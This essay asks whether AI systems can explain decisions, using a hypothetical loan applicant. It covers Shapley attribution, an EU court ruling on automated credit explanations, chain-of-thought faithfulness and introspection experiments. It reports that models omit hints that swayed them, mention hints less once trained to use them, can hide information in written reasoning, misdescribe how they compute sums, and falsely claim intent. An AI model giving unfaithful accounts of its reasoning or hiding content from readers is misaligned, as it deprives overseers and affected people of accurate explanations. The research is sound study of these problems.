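| Low income first | 660 − 550 = 110 | 700 − 660 = 40 |
| Average | 85 | 65 |

The averages add up to 150. Each fault gets what it costs alone plus half of the extra 50.

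Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized it for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Barez and colleagues cite their work as an example of *feature attribution*, which assigns shares of an output to parts of the input. Ten facts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and SmartCredit's list has about 100,000 entries, so for a real network a tool has to estimate the averages. Someone also has to decide what a file "without" a low income contains. If it contains an average income, Lucie's income will probably account for fewer points than if it contains a very high one, even though SmartCredit has treated her the same way in both cases.

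The 85 and the 65 fairly summarize how the score depends on the two facts, but Lucie can't tell from them what SmartCredit took her late payments to show, if anything. One network might have a state that represents late payers as short of money, and another a state that represents them as forgetful. Both could give the four scores in the table, and the tool would attribute 85 points to late payments either way. The difference could matter to Lucie, because evidence of her savings would count against her being short of money but not against her being forgetful.

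Shapley attribution can give a share of the credit for an output to a fact that the system never used. Program A declined Lucie without reading her income, and program B declined her without reading her payment history. If we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, whichever of these two faults we add first changes the result from 0 to 1, and the other then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each fault gets one half, and this is the same for both programs.

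### What the bank has to tell her

If Lucie lives in the European Union, the law may help her get a better answer. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good.

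An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by not giving CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

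SmartCredit shows why a formula isn't enough. If the bank gave Lucie all the weights, she could in principle recalculate her score, but she wouldn't know what to do before applying again. The table of four scores would help her much more.

The words "actually applied" seem to mean that the explanation must be faithful. A bank that told Lucie a plausible story about her income, when her income had made no difference, wouldn't be describing the procedure it had applied. The requirement may also go further than the suggestion about different data, because Lucie couldn't learn from that whether the bank had used program A or program B. But the judgment doesn't require the bank to find a state in SmartCredit that is about late payments. An accurate account of which data mattered and how they changed the score might satisfy the law even if the network had no contentful reasons.

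Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company that objects on this ground must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the customer's rights against the company's. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal summary, business secrecy therefore doesn't prevent an authority or court from seeing the information. National law also can't automatically deny the customer access because a trade secret is involved.

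The CJEU doesn't decide such disputes itself, so the case went back to the Austrian court, which has to apply the ruling. The ruling also binds courts in other member states that face a similar question. A bank elsewhere in the EU therefore can't answer a customer like Lucie just by sending her a formula.

### Reasons that come before the answer

SmartCredit can't write, so the bank might ask its chatbot to explain a SmartCredit score. The chatbot has no access to the calculation and can only go by Lucie's file and what it has learned about credit in general. The bank could instead have a language model decide on the loan. Many recent models are *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer, so the explanation comes before the decision.

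An explanation written before the answer can at least be a cause of it, since whatever a language model writes becomes part of its next input. If the model writes "She has missed four payments" and then "Decline", it calculated the refusal from input that included the sentence about payments. That sentence may still have made no difference, just as some entries in Lucie's file may have had no effect on her score.

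Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning steps produced its answer by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes experiments from 2023 in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, put mistakes in it or paraphrased it. How much the answers depended on the written steps varied a lot from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could sometimes reach the right answer even after such changes. The steps weren't necessary in those cases, but they may still have contributed to the original answer, because the model may have had two ways of reaching it.

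Even words that affect the answer might not do so through their ordinary meaning. Suppose training has led a model to write "however" before it refuses a loan, and the word then makes a refusal more likely. Replacing "however" with "but" might change the decision, even though the sentence would mean much the same. Young cites work by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who showed that models can hide information in their written reasoning in a form people can't read. Writing more also lets the network do more calculations before it answers, which might improve the answer whatever the words mean.

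To test whether the ordinary meaning matters, we can change the wording and the meaning separately. If the model makes the same decision after "She missed four payments" and "Four of her payments never arrived", but a different one after "She made all four payments", that would be good evidence that the decision depends on what the sentence means in English. This is like the swap of Texas for California, except that a sentence anyone can read now carries the content.

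For some problems, people can guarantee that the written steps produce the answer. Qing Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program, which a computer then ran to get the answer. Young points out that this doesn't work for open-ended questions, which nobody knows how to turn into a program. The method also doesn't explain why the model wrote that particular program.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

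A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still omit something else that affected it. Chen and colleagues tested for this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to Young, they used six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer that the model could agree with to flatter the user, a clue in the question's metadata, and information that it would be unethical to use. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

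A model might choose B for a question about viruses but switch to C when the prompt adds that a professor prefers C. If its reasoning then argues for C using only facts about viruses, it may give good reasons for C but omit the professor's preference, which caused the switch. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain these omissions.

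Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. The table gives some of the results:

| Test | Model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
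| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young, lowest | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

The two rates given for DeepSeek-R1 are quite different, so neither measures how faithful it is in general. Young also mentions a study of logical puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The rate also depends on how answers are classified. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

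Some of the influenced answers may not be due to the hint's content. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer, and sometimes the new answer will happen to be the hinted one. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by adding irrelevant sentences of the same length. Such coincidences are unlikely to explain most of the omissions, but they are another reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

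In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. If the bank showed Lucie only the final answer, she would often miss an influence that the model had acknowledged in its reasoning.

Models also leave things out of their stated reasoning when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in models' reasoning about ordinary questions. Suppose we ask a model whether Lucie earns more than her neighbour and, in a separate conversation, whether her neighbour earns more than Lucie. If it answers "yes" both times, with a different argument each time, something other than those arguments, perhaps a tendency to answer "yes", probably produced at least one of the answers.

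Training can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for using hints, the models' reasoning mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. That isn't very surprising if the reward depends on the answer, since mentioning the hint then earns no extra reward.

Bowen Baker and colleagues argued that a model's written reasoning can help people notice dangerous behaviour even if it isn't a full record of what the model did. Researchers call reasoning *monitorable* to the extent that someone reading it can detect what they need to know about the model's behaviour. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its latest model's written reasoning had become less monitorable. The bank therefore can't assume that a newer model will give Lucie a better explanation, even though Chua and Evans found that reasoning models acknowledged influences far more often than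 ordinary ones.

### Adding one way and describing another

A model can also misdescribe how it does a simple sum. Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to the news site TechSpot, one part of the network estimates the sum at about 92, while another part works on the last digits, 6 and 9. Since 6 and 9 make 15, the answer has to end in 5, and the nearest such number to 92 is 95.

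But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three other models also add in an unfamiliar way. They represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched out along a line, and seem to add by turning it, much as the Clock procedure does for modular addition.

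The model probably learned to add and to describe addition from different parts of its training. Getting sums right helped it predict some text, and repeating what people say about carrying helped it predict other text. Neither required the description to match how the network adds.

We could take the question "How did you get 95?" as a request for a reason to believe that the answer is 95. The schoolbook method is then a good reply because it shows that 95 is right, though it would not help someone who wants to know how this network calculated the sum. People do something similar when they remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but explain it by adding up eights. Lucie should still be cautious, because a model could likewise give her a sound justification for refusing a loan when something else had produced the refusal.

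### Planting a concept and asking about it

A model's reports about its internal states are hard to check if nobody knows what those states are. In 2025, Lindsey addressed this by inserting a known state himself. To find a pattern for "bread", for instance, he recorded a model's activations after a request to write about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might plant a "thought" in its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

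Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named a concept planted at the best layer and strength in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a planted concept before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. Planting concepts also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

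Lindsey thinks a genuine introspective report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, without relying on what the model has already written. The model must also represent the state *as* its own. A planted pattern for "bread" might make the model write "bread", much as it might make it write a recipe, without the model representing that it is thinking about bread. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown such a representation directly.

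Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking for a reason. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model answered that it was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal state at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer seems to have depended on its internal state before the word appeared, which is what we would want from a report about reasons. But its claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had inserted it.

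Others have found similar abilities in models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports them in Qwen-32B, even when the researchers planted the concept only earlier in the conversation. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two larger models with 821 concepts. At the layers where detection worked best, one model reported a planted thought in 53.9% of coherent replies and the other in 31.7%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. But at best, the models named the right concept only about 13 or 14% of the time.

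When the model Qwen3-235B named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had planted. If the model could partly identify the planted concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to it, as "cake" is to "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something has affected them and then make up a plausible account of what it was.

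*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the separation with evidence from inside a model, where detecting a planted concept and naming it relied on largely different parts of the network. The ability to tell trials with a planted concept from trials without one appeared only in later training. Before that, the model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not a concept had been planted. Later training also seems to suppress this ability, since removing a pattern linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

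In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that even detection has much to do with introspection. In some trials, they didn't change the activations but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported a planted thought in these trials. When the options were a planted thought, a manipulated prompt and nothing unusual, the models still couldn't reliably tell the first two apart. They may only be detecting that something is odd, whether it is in the activations or the prompt.

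Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did, so the models may also have been using the input rather than reading their internal states. Singh and colleagues conclude that these tests don't show that models can introspect, but they don't rule it out.

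A later test asks a model where a disturbance is, rather than whether there is one. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations at one of them and asked which one. The fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing, but a simple probe reading the model's activations scored 99.1%. Early in training, the probe had already scored 98.3% while the model was still at chance, and it did better than chance even on a network with random weights. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can report it without access to much else in its calculation.

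Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the records didn't contain. But in another study, a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's.

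Even a reliable detector of planted thoughts might not help Lucie much. Late payments are ordinary in a credit file, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies may not respond to hers. And if the model could report only that something had affected its decision, she still wouldn't know what it was.

A 2025 experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues is closer to what Lucie needs. Singh and colleagues explain that Plunkett's team trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a choice, and found that the models could report those weights accurately. A bank's model might be able to report that it usually gives late payments more weight than income. But the models in the experiment may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it, so an accurate report of the usual weights could still be wrong about Lucie's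 case.

Researchers are trying to train models to give better reports of their internal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) changes those states during training, so that a good report has to depend on the state itself and not on something that usually accompanies it. The paper leaves open whether models have any special access to their own states without such training.

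A bank can test a model's explanation of a loan decision. If the model writes that it refused Lucie a loan because of her late payments, the bank can remove them from her file and run it again. If the model still refuses her, the bank can put the late payments back and raise the income listed in her file instead. If the model then approves the loan, the late payments weren't the reason for the refusal.
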